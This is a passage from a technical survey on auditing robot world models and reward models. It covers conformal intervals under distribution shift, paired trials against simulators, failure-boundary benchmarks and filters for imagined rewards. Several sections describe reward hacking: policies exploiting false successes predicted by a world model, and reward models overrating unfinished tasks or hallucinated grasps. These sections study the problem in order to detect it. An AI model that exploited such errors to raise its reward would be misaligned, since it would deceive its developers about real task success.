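Without weights, the shift reduced coverage, although neither the robot nor the model had changed. Weighting restored it. Mittal and Gupta also prove that errors in the weights lower the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true test distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. That distance was below 1% here. Under the strongest shift, capping the weights at 5 raised the effective number of points from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

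The test was favourable because the classifier received the single quantity that defined the shift, whereas a real new policy may differ from the old one in ways nobody has measured. Calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions. Restoring coverage did little to identify where the model is reliable. Under the strongest shift, the limit was 1.28, while the average error over the 192 transitions was 0.82 and the largest was 1.46.

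The guarantee covers one step at a time. After the first step, a new policy visits states at different rates as well as choosing different actions, so the weights must account for both. Covering a whole rollout is harder still, because every step must stay within its interval. If each of 20 steps had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, only 12% of rollouts would meet that condition.

### Automated judges and reward models

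It is easiest to get a language-model judge's interval to agree with the reference label on familiar tasks. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) built conformal intervals around judges' scores, and average coverage approached 90% as the calibration set grew. In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) asked what happens when the judge moves to a different task. They used two labels, correct and incorrect, so each prediction is a set containing one label or both. A set with both labels always covers the truth but gives the user no information.

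Their method divides inputs into groups and estimates how common each group is before and after a move between tasks. Because these estimates come from limited samples, the method considers every set of weights consistent with them and includes any label that at least one set allows. They tested it on 336 such moves, using eight judges and a target of 90%.

| Method | Average coverage | Moves with coverage below 90% | Average labels per set |
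|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Estimated group weights | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 |
| CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |
| Group weights tuned on 60 labels from the new task | 98.4% | 11 | 1.92 |

The unweighted method's average coverage is close to the target, even though coverage fell short on 128 moves. CS-WCP reduced that number mostly by giving less informative answers. Its sets averaged 1.87 labels, so about 87% of them contained both labels. A method that ignored the input, returning both labels 96.2% of the time and an empty set otherwise, would match CS-WCP's coverage with an average of 1.92 labels.

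Shihab and Afrin prove that this problem is unavoidable if the relation between inputs and labels can change freely. Any method that guarantees 90% coverage must then average at least 1.8 labels per set. In a check on labelled samples from both tasks, 71 of the 336 moves showed a significant mismatch with the assumptions. The check cannot distinguish a changed relation from groups that were too coarse, and passing it does not show that the assumptions hold.

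In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards and used conformal calibration to set the width of each interval. Scores with narrower intervals were more reliable on HelpSteer, a set of rated chatbot answers, where the average error was 0.42 on the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and 0.60 on a random half. Pan and colleagues also prove a form of coverage at individual inputs, but it holds only as the calibration set grows without limit and the predicted ranges converge to the true ones. Their calibration data come from the training distribution, and they acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training could make the intervals unreliable. They did not measure coverage after such a shift.

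*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage while a policy was learning. A judge extracted a few features to summarise each answer, and the weights were updated at every training step to match the policy's latest answers. On a synthetic task in which a small language model picks the best of several candidates, coverage averaged 93% over training, against a target of 90%. The paper did not test an unweighted version, so the result does not show that the weights were needed. The average could also hide a fall in coverage near the end of training.

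Reward hacking is a harder test than a synthetic task. In the earlier best-of-n example, a reward model scored 99.9% of answers exactly right and overrated the rest by 10 points. A calibration set of 99 answers has a 91% chance of including no overrated answer, so the conformal interval would have zero width and cover 99.9% of ordinary answers. With best-of-1,000, 63% of the chosen answers are overrated, and coverage falls to 37%.

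With the correct weights, an overrated answer would get an infinitely wide interval, which would serve as a warning. Overrated answers are 632 times as common among the chosen answers as in the calibration set, so when the auditor tests one, about 95% of the total weight goes to the imaginary infinite error. But the auditor can assign that weight only by recognising what distinguishes these answers. If the auditor relies on a few features that don't separate an overrated answer from a good one, both receive the same weight and the same narrow interval.

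## Do world models predict failure under the conditions where policies really fail?

People test a policy in a world model mainly to learn how often the policy will succeed and which conditions will make it fail. A bound on the model's single-step error isn't enough to predict whether a robot will finish its task. An auditor can check the model's predictions by running the same policy in the world model and in a reference environment, then comparing the outcomes.

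### Paired trials

A paired trial begins with a run on a real robot or in a trusted simulator. The auditor records the first camera frame, the robot's starting joint positions and the instruction, gives them to the world model, and runs the same policy there. Someone then labels each run as a success or a failure.

In a closed-loop test, the policy sees the predicted frames and chooses its own actions, as it would in ordinary use. In a replay test, the auditor feeds the world model the actions recorded in the reference run. Replay shows whether the model predicts the results of given actions, but not how the policy would respond to the model's mistakes. Suppose the model places a cube 2 cm too far to the left. In the closed-loop test, the policy reaches further left and may still grasp the predicted cube. In replay, the arm goes to the cube's true position and misses the predicted one, so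 the model predicts failure for a run that succeeded.

### Agreement in success rates

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, trained a world model on 30 hours of video of a robot arm playing with objects, mostly unsupervised. They built 18 policies of varying quality and ran each one 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the world model. The real and predicted success rates correlated at 0.877. With only 18 policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95.

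Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used a real arm in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*. They replayed recorded actions from two policies on five tasks, which included putting a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans into a bowl. The correlation was 0.870 after they fine-tuned the world model on 50 recordings of each task, all from one of the two policies. Because they fine-tuned and tested the model on the same tasks, the result is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

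*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, as its reference. Four policies each attempted three tasks with both ordinary and unfamiliar surface textures, ten times for each combination. The world model then replayed the actions from all 240 episodes.

| World model | Reference | Trials | Actions | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | Real robot | 18 policies, 20 real runs each | Closed loop | 0.877 |
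| WEAVER, fine-tuned | Real robot | 2 policies, 5 tasks, 20 runs per task | Replay | 0.870 |
| DreamTrue | Simulator | 4 policies, 240 runs in total | Replay | 0.964 |
| Ctrl-World, same test as DreamTrue | Simulator | 4 policies, 240 runs in total | Replay | 0.860 |

Even a perfect world model would not exactly match the real results in a test like PlayWorld's. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the difference between the success rates in 20 real runs and 50 imagined ones would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points from chance alone. Replay avoids much of this noise because each imagined run has the same start and actions as the real run it is compared with.

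*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded individual runs instead of correlating success rates. Its benchmark has 2,989 real-robot trajectories on eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from policies. World models from more than 100 teams produced closed-loop runs to match these trajectories, and people graded a sample of the runs from 0 to 3. A run effectively earned two points for the right outcome and one for good video. The sample contained 324,000 short segments, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes at 20 to 30 segments each.

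The average grade can hide how often a model gets the outcome right. The average is 2 whether every run shows the right outcome in poor video, or half the runs are perfect and the other half show the wrong outcome in good video. Video quality also counts toward the grade, which may partly explain the grade's 0.78 correlation with measures of visual fidelity. But in the ALOHA-2 comparison, the model with better video was worse at predicting real success.

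Some automatic measures correlated negatively with the grade. For background consistency, which measures how stable the scene looks, the correlation was −0.45. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can score well on it by producing a still image and ignoring the robot's actions. They also found that several video generators produced plausible short clips but lost track of objects and viewpoints over 40 seconds. They report that GigaWorld-1 beat strong rivals by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement, but this is not a correlation between success rates, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table.

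### Errors in both directions

Success rates can also agree because opposite errors cancel. Li and colleagues compared the outcome of every imagined episode with the simulator's.

| World model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Episodes with the wrong outcome | Net error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 39 of 240 | +5.4 points |
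| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 23 of 240 | +0.4 points |

DreamTrue predicted the overall success rate almost exactly, but it showed the wrong outcome in nearly one in ten episodes. Its predicted success rates for each combination of task, policy and setting were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World.

World models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show tasks going well, often predict successes that don't happen. Yin and colleagues tested this by training one model on six hours of demonstrations and another on six hours of robot play, then sorting more than 500 test clips by what happened in them. On successful clips, the two models' frames were almost equally far from the real ones (0.084 and 0.082 on a standard measure of image distance), so an audit using only those clips would have rated the models about equal. On missed grasps, the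 distance was 0.080 for the demonstration model and 0.066 for the play model.

The most common error in the models trained on human data was predicting a success that didn't happen. A policy trained further inside the demonstration model exploited these false successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

Jain and colleagues found instead that, before fine-tuning on their tasks, both WEAVER and Ctrl-World tended to underestimate how often the policies succeeded. The models had particular difficulty with pouring beans, probably because their training data included few examples of loose grains. Ctrl-World overestimated success in one study and underestimated it in another, so an auditor can't correct its predictions by subtracting a fixed amount.

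### How a high correlation can hide a large error

Correlation isn't affected by an error that shifts all the policies' success rates by the same amount. Suppose an auditor tests four policies, each in 90 trials with the cube in the middle of the table and 10 with it near the edge. The world model is exactly right about the middle trials, but it predicts success in every edge trial, where all four policies really fail.

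| Policy | Real success, middle | Real success, edge | Real success, overall | Predicted success, edge | Predicted success, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 28% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 36% | 100% | 46% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 64% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 72% | 100% | 82% |

Every overall prediction is 10 points too high, so the correlation is 1.00 and the model ranks the policies correctly on this mix of trials. However, its predictions would mislead anyone who planned to use the robot near the edge.

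Pooling several tasks can also inflate a correlation, because any reasonable model will predict higher success rates on easy tasks than on hard ones. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 85% and 90% of the time on an easy task, and the model predicts 90%, 85% and 80%. On a hard task they succeed 10%, 15% and 20% of the time, and the model predicts 20%, 15% and 10%. The model ranks the policies in reverse order on both tasks, yet the correlation across all six results is 0.97.

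Pooling tasks may partly explain why Ctrl-World's correlation on RoboTwin was 0.860 in *DreamTrue* but only 0.173 in *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). *DreamTrue* pooled three tasks, while *WorldFailBench* compared policies within each of 20 tasks and averaged the results. *WorldFailBench* also used closed-loop tests and different policies, so pooling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

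### How and when the policy fails

Besides success rates, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a world model shows the right kind of failure, at the right stage of the task and under the right conditions. Showing the wrong failure can mislead a developer who is trying to fix a policy. If a robot drops a cloth but the world model shows it reaching for the basket instead, the developer may try to improve how the policy chooses targets when the real problem is its grip.

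They tested seven world models on RoboTwin, and six of those on both LIBERO, a single-arm simulator, and the G1, a real humanoid robot. For each platform, they fine-tuned the models on the same expert recordings. They collected 50 reference runs for each task and policy, for a total of 5,000 on RoboTwin, 1,500 on LIBERO and 400 on the G1. They also ran the policies a second time in both simulators to see how much the results varied by chance.

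Two experts labelled each failure as one of planning, such as choosing the wrong object or skipping a step, or one of execution, such as missing a grasp. They agreed on 92% of labels, and a third person settled the rest. The failure-type error is the average gap between the reference and predicted frequencies of the two types. Suppose a policy fails in 25 of 50 reference runs, with 5 planning failures and 20 execution failures. In the world model it also fails in 25 of 50 runs, but with 15 planning failures and 10 execution failures. The success rates match, but planning failures occur in 10% of reference runs and 30% of world-model runs, and execution failures in 40% and 20%. Both gaps are 20 percentage points, so the failure-type error is also 20 points.

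The experts also recorded the stage at which each run went decisively wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. The stage correlation measures whether policies that fail more often at a given stage in the reference also do so in the world model. The table gives the results on RoboTwin.

| World model | Correlation of success rates | Failure-type error (points) | Stage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
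| Simulator, run again | 0.942 | 6.1 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 15.9 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 18.4 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 17.1 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 21.1 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 23.6 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 33.5 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 22.4 | −0.123 |

Failure-type errors ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points, well above the 6.1-point difference between two runs of the simulator. DW05 compared policies' success rates best, but it gave almost no information about which policies failed at which stage. Each correlation covers only five policies, three of them versions of the same one, but the simulator's results were stable enough across repeat runs to predict.

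On a task that required arranging three blocks by size, the FastWAM policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and at placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. The total failure rates across all named stages were much closer, at 88% in the reference and 76% in DreamDojo. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks, even though the policy failed most often at grasping the small one.

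On LIBERO, DreamDojo identified the stage where policies failed but greatly overestimated how often they failed there. In a task that began with picking up a tin of soup, three policies failed at that first grasp in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, while DreamDojo predicted failure rates of 100%, 100% and 98%.

The real-robot tests on the G1 covered only sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Failure-type errors ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points, but without repeat runs on the robot it is hard to tell how much of this variation was due to chance. The best model also depended on the task. Across four policies, A2World's failure-type frequencies had a correlation of 0.51 with the real ones for sweeping, but −0.21 for collecting clothes.

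### Finding the failure boundary

A failure boundary is the set of conditions at which a policy goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. To find points on such boundaries, Zhang and colleagues started from scenes where a policy succeeded and changed the position, orientation or size of one object in small steps. They ran the policy ten times in simulation at each step and looked for neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They kept 60 such pairs for each simulator, 20 for each kind of change.

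With only ten runs at each condition, some of these differences will be due to chance. If a policy's true success rate is 50% at both conditions, the measured rates will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 26% of the time. The team therefore kept the list of pairs unchanged, ran the simulator another ten times at each condition, and used only the new results as the reference. They then ran the same policy in each world model ten times at each condition.

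For a pair of conditions i and j, let S(i) and S(j) be the success rates. The change is

Δ = S(i) − S(j)

Write Δ_ref for the change in the simulator and Δ_wm for the change in the world model. The benchmark then uses two measures:

order accuracy = share of pairs for which Δ_ref × Δ_wm > 0

gap error = average of |Δ_ref − Δ_wm|

Order accuracy measures how often the model correctly identifies the less reliable condition, and a prediction of no change counts as wrong. Gap error measures how far the predicted size of the change is from the actual size. The published scores average the pairs within each combination of task, policy and starting scene, then average across combinations.

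In one pair, a policy called LingBot-VLA-v2 had to pick up a bottle. Its success rate in the simulator fell from 100% with the bottle turned by −60° to 0% at −80°, so Δ_ref = 1.0. A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 both predicted a fall of 20 points, so Δ_wm = 0.2. The product Δ_ref × Δ_wm is positive, so the pair counts as correct for order accuracy for both models, but their gap error is |1.0 − 0.2| = 0.8. Another model predicted no change, which gives a gap error of 1.0 and no credit for order. The other four predicted that the policy would do better at −80°.

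Here are the results for all 60 RoboTwin pairs.

| World model | Order accuracy: position | Order accuracy: orientation | Order accuracy: size | Gap error: position | Gap error: orientation | Gap error: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, run again | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| A2World | 0.685 | 0.410 | 0.455 | 0.515 | 0.619 | 0.576 |
| BWM | 0.685 | 0.256 | 0.364 | 0.529 | 0.614 | 0.589 |
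| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 0.583 | 0.321 | 0.394 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.758 | 0.459 | 0.719 | 0.500 |
| DreamDojo | 0.602 | 0.321 | 0.364 | 0.509 | 0.677 | 0.633 |
| DW05 | 0.556 | 0.308 | 0.288 | 0.503 | 0.658 | 0.636 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.491 | 0.590 | 0.424 | 0.481 | 0.492 | 0.591 |

No model was reliable for all three kinds of change. Ctrl-World was the best on size but had the largest gap error on orientation, so an auditor who checked only size would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

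The models also made the policies look less sensitive than they were. Across seven models and 60 pairs, they understated the size of the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). These comparisons are not independent, because all seven models used the same pairs. Some understatement is also expected from the test's design, because the team chose pairs with large changes, and no prediction can overstate a fall in the reference rate from 100% to 0%.

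The predictions on LIBERO were even less useful. Order accuracy was between 0 and 0.175, and the lowest gap errors were 0.517 for position, 0.514 for orientation and 0.504 for size. A model that always predicted no change would have done almost as well. Its gap error would equal the average size of the true change. A model with an order accuracy of zero never predicts a change in the right direction, so its gap error must be at least that average. The smallest gap errors among such models are 0.528 for position, 0.543 for orientation and 0.530 for size, so the best model for each kind of change beat a prediction of no change by at most 0.03.

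In one LIBERO example, a policy's success at putting a book in a caddy fell from 100% to 70% when the book's angle changed from 40° to 50°. DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim 2.0 predicted 0% at both angles. They missed the drop because they underestimated success at both angles, so a small predicted change doesn't always mean that a model overestimates success.

The benchmark can't distinguish a missing boundary from a slightly misplaced one, because the models ran only at the two conditions in each pair. If a world model showed the bottle task failing between −80° and −100° instead of between −60° and −80°, it would predict no change on the tested pair, although its boundary is only one step away. An auditor could find misplaced boundaries by running the models along the whole range, which takes only computing time. The benchmark also can't detect invented boundaries, where the model predicts a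 sudden failure but the policy keeps working, because it includes only pairs where the outcome changed in the simulator.

Zhang and colleagues tested boundaries only in simulation. Their results show how well the models reproduce RoboTwin and LIBERO, but not whether the same models would place a real robot's boundaries better or worse.

### Choosing the next real trial

Paired trials can also train an estimate of where the world model is accurate. LaGrassa and Kroemer's model deviation estimators estimate the model's error for single steps. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer later added active learning, in which the learner chooses which data to collect next, and focused that choice on the robot's task.

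An auditor can apply the same idea by looking for the trial most likely to correct a mistake that matters for the policy. Suppose the tolerance is 10 mm and the estimator gives an expected error and a standard deviation for four kinds of push (the numbers are invented). If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the auditor can calculate the chance that each kind is on the wrong side of the tolerance, then multiply it by how often the policy makes that push.

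| Kind of push | Estimated error | Standard deviation | Chance of being misclassified | Share of the policy's pushes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the cube | 2 mm | 2 mm | Near 0% | 55% | Near 0% |
| Off-centre | 8 mm | 4 mm | 31% | 30% | 9.3% |
| Corner | 12 mm | 4 mm | 31% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Corner, near the table's edge | 40 mm | 10 mm | 0.1% | 5% | Near 0% |

The next trial should be an off-centre push. Testing the last row, which has the greatest uncertainty, would almost certainly confirm that the model is invalid there. An error on the off-centre push would also be more dangerous, because the auditor currently counts that push as valid and a planner would rely on the prediction. After each trial, the auditor updates the estimates and recalculates the table.

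The auditor can find a failure boundary along a single range in fewer trials by repeatedly halving the interval. The RoboTwin search moved objects up to 40 cm from their starting position in steps of 4 cm, so testing every step in one direction takes ten conditions, or 100 runs at ten runs each. If the policy works at the start and fails at 40 cm, the auditor can test near the midpoint, then continue in whichever half contains the change. This takes at most five conditions, or 50 runs, including the one at 40 cm. Halving works only if success falls once along the range. A policy that fails when an object is turned by 60° may succeed again at 120°, so rotations need a wider scan first.

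Trials chosen in these ways overrepresent difficult conditions. Their average error would overstate the model's error in ordinary use, and they can't serve directly as the calibration set for a conformal interval. The auditor needs a separate random sample of the policy's ordinary runs to estimate average error and calibrate the interval.

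## What happens when a reward model scores futures that a world model imagined?

In a paired trial, a person or a simulator can judge whether an imagined run succeeded. When developers generate thousands of imagined runs, they usually have a reward model judge the predicted videos instead, which adds a second source of error. The world model may predict a success that would not happen, and the reward model may misjudge the video.

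Write R(imagined) for the reward model's score on the imagined video, R(real) for its score on a real video of the same actions, and u for the true value of the outcome. Then

R(imagined) − u = [R(imagined) − R(real)] + [R(real) − u]

Suppose a gripper misses a cube, but the world model shows a clean grasp. The true value is 0.1. The reward model gives the imagined video 0.9 and would give the real one 0.3. The total error is 0.8. The difference between the videos accounts for 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3), and the reward model's error on the real video accounts for 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1). The two errors can also cancel, for example if the world model wrongly shows a miss and the reward model mistakes it for a grasp.

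*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), which introduces MeRL, derives a limit on the first bracket. If a change of one unit in a frame's visual features changes the score by at most L, then the score for an imagined frame is off by at most L times the distance between its features and those of the real frame. These errors add up over a rollout. As with the earlier distance bound, L may be very large when objects make contact. The limit does not cover the second bracket.

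In practice, errors in either the world model or the reward model can mislead a policy. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a text game in which the policy tried to dance in a closet. The world model generated a response saying that dancing was impossible there, but added ten points to the score. The points led the policy to try singing next. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that scored a nut-assembly task as successful before the robot had finished. A policy trained on those scores received increasing predicted reward without ever completing the task.

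The two models' errors can also reinforce each other. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) trained world models to produce robot videos that reward models scored highly, and some of the resulting videos got high scores despite violating the task. This kind of training pushes the world model towards mistakes that the reward model overrates.

An auditor can look for false successes by replaying known failures. In *Rollback* (2026), researchers replayed eight failed attempts by a real robot to extract a block, five times each, in a world model. The reward model scored none of the 40 imagined runs as a success. But even if it wrongly scored 30% of failed attempts as successes, a sample of eight would include no such attempt about 6% of the time. The replays also used fixed actions, so they don't show what happens when a policy can search for false successes.

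### The highest score is too high on average

Suppose five candidate action sequences all have a true value of 0.50. The world model and the reward model add independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the five scores has an expected value of 0.62.

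*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates is enough to cause it, even without reward hacking or bias. The overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart, because the choice then depends more on true value than on noise. This result still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation in 2007.

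Suppose one of the five candidates is an existing training example, and a developer replaces it whenever another scores more than 0.15 higher. With these errors, the developer would replace it about 35% of the time, even though no candidate is better.

### Auditing the predicted reward

In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise overrated command sequences. They wanted to improve OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands, by giving it better examples to imitate. For each starting state, they had an existing example, called Source, and four alternatives generated by OpenVLA. Each candidate had at most eight commands and lasted at most 0.4 seconds. A world model turned the first frame and the commands into an imagined video, and the team also executed every candidate in the LIBERO simulator.

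To train and test the reward model and the audit network, they built a separate set of 32,000 pairs of imagined videos and executions, with four candidates of varied quality for each of 8,000 starting states. The simulator's records gave each execution a score from 0 to 1 for task progress (P), pursuing the correct goal (G), manipulation quality (M), safety (S) and stability (E). The reference value is

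u = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E) × (0.35 + 0.65S)

The score is capped at 0.339 if S is below 0.34, and at 0.666 if P and G are both below 0.67. Suppose an arm moves a cube towards the right place but hits an obstacle, with P = 0.8, G = 0.9, M = 0.5, E = 0.6 and S = 0.3. The formula gives 0.74 × 0.545 = 0.40, which the safety cap lowers to 0.339.

The reward model predicts this value from the imagined video, the instruction and the commands. If û is its prediction, a candidate counts as overestimated when

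û ≥ 0.58, u ≤ 0.42 and û − u ≥ 0.20

A prediction of 0.70 for the arm that hit the obstacle would meet all three conditions.

The audit network has only about 25,000 parameters. Its inputs are the reward model's predicted value, predictions for the five qualities and measures of uncertainty, along with 20 simple facts about the imagined video, such as brightness, sharpness and the amount of change between frames. The simulator's results are only training labels. The network outputs a risk between 0 and 1 that the reward model overestimated the candidate.

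To choose an example, the method takes the candidate with the highest predicted value. This candidate replaces Source if its predicted value is more than 0.15 above Source's and its risk is at most 0.50. Otherwise the method keeps Source, without trying the second-best candidate. In one set of block-pushing attempts, Source had a predicted value of 0.62. The top candidate had a predicted value of 0.83 but a risk of 0.72, so the method kept Source. Both had pushed the block over the line, but the top candidate had also hit an obstacle.

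OpenVLA then imitates the recorded execution of the chosen candidate, so an overrated candidate gives it a poor but real example. The team had already executed every candidate, so the experiment tests how well the method chooses among them, not how many trials it could save.

### Which model makes the error?

Kong and colleagues trained separate reward models with and without video and had each choose the best of five candidates in each of 384 test states. Top-1 accuracy is the share of states in which the model chose the candidate with the highest reference value.

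| Input to the reward model | Top-1 accuracy | Average reference value of choices |
|---|---|---|
| First image, instruction and commands | 29.95% | 0.4527 |
| Same, with imagined video | 33.07% | 0.4603 |
| Same, with recorded video | 50.52% | 0.4735 |
| Best possible choice | 100% | 0.4871 |

With imagined video, the reward model picked the best candidate in only 12 more states than with no video, and chance could explain much of that difference. With recorded video, it picked the best candidate in 67 more states than with imagined video, so errors in the imagined video clearly matter. But even with recorded video, it missed the best candidate about half the time.

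These figures don't show how much of the error comes from each model. By top-1 accuracy, the gap that remains with recorded video (49.5 points) is nearly three times the gap between imagined and recorded video (17.5 points). By average reference value, the two gaps are about equal (0.0136 and 0.0132).

The reward models also differed between rows. A reward model trained on imagined videos may learn to compensate for the world model's usual mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate either bracketed term in the earlier formula. Some of the remaining gap may come from missing information, because the reference value uses contact and motion data that may not be visible in a video. To separate the two terms, an auditor should have one fixed reward model score the imagined and recorded videos of the same actions.

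### Effect on the policy

Choosing by predicted value alone replaced Source in 310 of the 384 test states, and 219 of these replacements (71%) were worse than Source. The full method made 111 replacements, of which 59 (53%) were worse. The average reference value was nearly the same (0.4603 against 0.4602) because the full method also made fewer good replacements.

Only 23 of the 310 top candidates met the definition of overestimated. The audit network detected them with an AUROC of 0.77, although with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.89. It was equally good at detecting candidates that were merely worse than Source. These were much more common, so much of the network's benefit may come from rejecting them.

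The team measured the effect on OpenVLA by training it on 800 examples chosen in different ways and testing it on 40 simulated tasks. They repeated the training with three random seeds and ran 2,000 test episodes per seed. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation across seeds.

| How the examples were chosen | Replacements | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0 | 73.25% ± 0.68 |
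| Predicted value and margin | 348 | 74.78% ± 0.63 |
| Same, random subset | 230 | 74.15% ± 0.63 |
| Same, largest predicted advantage | 230 | 75.55% ± 0.50 |
| Same, lowest risk by logistic regression | 230 | 75.65% ± 0.52 |
| Same, with the audit network | 230 | 76.25% ± 0.58 |

The full method beat Source by 3.00 points, and the audit network accounted for 1.47 of them. A stricter margin alone would have achieved about half of that 1.47. Keeping only the 230 candidates with the largest predicted advantage raised success by 0.77 points, and choosing the 230 with the audit network instead added another 0.70.

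Across the three seeds, the gain over Source ranged from 2.85 to 3.20 points, and the gain over the largest predicted advantage ranged from 0.50 to 0.85. Each method reused its chosen examples for every seed, so these ranges don't show how results would vary with different starting states. Success rose by 5.73 points on LIBERO's long tasks but fell by 1.00 on its Goal tasks.

The team also tested the method on recordings of a real robot arm, using 20 sets of five attempts for each of three tasks. Choosing one attempt from each set by predicted value alone picked 45 successes out of 60, and the full method picked 47. The number of successes without a collision or other fault rose from 35 to 42. The reward model scored recordings of real attempts, so this test did not involve a world model. Kong and colleagues give no results for the margin alone or for always keeping Source, so the improvement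 may not come from the audit network.

### Would the audit network work for another policy?

The audit network learned from candidates built to vary in quality, and it still worked on candidates that OpenVLA generated. But the simulator, the world model and the reward model stayed the same. Kong and colleagues do not determine how much new execution data the network would need if the models or the candidates changed.

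The risk that a candidate is overestimated depends on how common overestimated candidates are. Suppose an input pattern appears in 60% of overestimated candidates and 10% of the others. If 7% of candidates are overestimated, as among OpenVLA's top candidates, a candidate with the pattern has about a 31% risk of being overestimated, and the network should accept it. If another policy narrowly misses more often and 30% of its candidates are overestimated, the risk is 72%, but a network trained on the first policy's candidates would still accept a candidate with the pattern.

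A new policy may also fail in ways that don't show up in the audit network's inputs. If the world model shows the policy's near misses as clean grasps and the reward model assigns them high confidence, the audit network receives almost the same numbers as for a real grasp. An auditor would therefore need to execute a sample of the new policy's top candidates. At OpenVLA's rate, only about seven of 100 executed candidates would be overestimated, too few to measure the network's accuracy well.

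### Other ways to filter or weight imagined rewards

*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filters candidates by consistency. Its world model imagines each candidate twice, and training uses a group of candidates only if their average rewards differ enough, the two rounds rank them similarly, and the rewards vary little between rounds. This can remove random errors, but a false grasp that appears in both rounds will pass the filter. The full method raised a policy's average success on five simulated tasks from 49.7% to 59.5%. The published comparisons vary the reward formula and the choice of states to imagine from, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

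Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward for suspicious video instead of discarding it. A separate network estimates a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

(1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward. With α = 0.3, even the most suspicious imagined success keeps 70% of its reward. On 50 video clips labelled by people, the hallucination score had an AUROC of 0.94, while image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance. Success rose from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on Goal. A stronger penalty of α = 1 raised Goal to 66.2%, so the right penalty depends on the task. The method addresses only the world model's error. If an imagined video accurately shows a failed grasp and the reward model scores it as a success, H should be low and the reward stays almost unchanged.

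When LucidWM, the method from Wen and colleagues, gives less weight to imagined rewards, it relies more on a learned estimate of the state's value, which can also be wrong.

MeRL estimates the visual error and the reward error in imagined rollouts. When the estimated errors are large, it uses less imagined data and shorter rollouts, and it gives less weight to suspicious segments. The estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the true errors on rollouts of two to four segments, and 0.64 on those of three to four. On altered LIBERO tasks, training with real data alone took an average of 103 rounds to reach a high success rate. Adding imagined data without these controls raised the average to 140 rounds, even though the researchers kept updating the world model. Adding it with the controls lowered the average to 92, so a developer who cannot estimate these errors may do better to leave the imagined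 data out.

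## How can a map of unreliable regions be checked against deployment?

A network trained to catch one policy's overrated candidates may miss those of the next policy, and any map of unreliable regions can go out of date in the same way. The auditor draws the map from inputs collected for the audit, but users, robots and later policies produce different ones. Checking the map against real use takes five steps, which the auditor repeats for as long as the model stays in use:

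1. Collect and describe a random sample of the inputs met in use.
2. Test whether they differ from the audit set.
3. Estimate how much use falls in each mapped region.
4. Obtain reference outcomes for inputs sampled both inside and outside the flagged regions.
5. Revise the map, and test any new rule on fresh inputs.

### Describing the inputs

For a world model, the inputs are the states and actions in the robot's logs. A reward model affects users only through the policy it trains, so the auditor needs both the prompts and answers the reward model scored and users' later conversations with the chatbot. Each record should include its date and the policy version.

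The auditor should also record what the sample leaves out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but excluded business accounts and every conversation with an attached file. A sample like theirs can't show how well a reward model scores answers about an attached contract.

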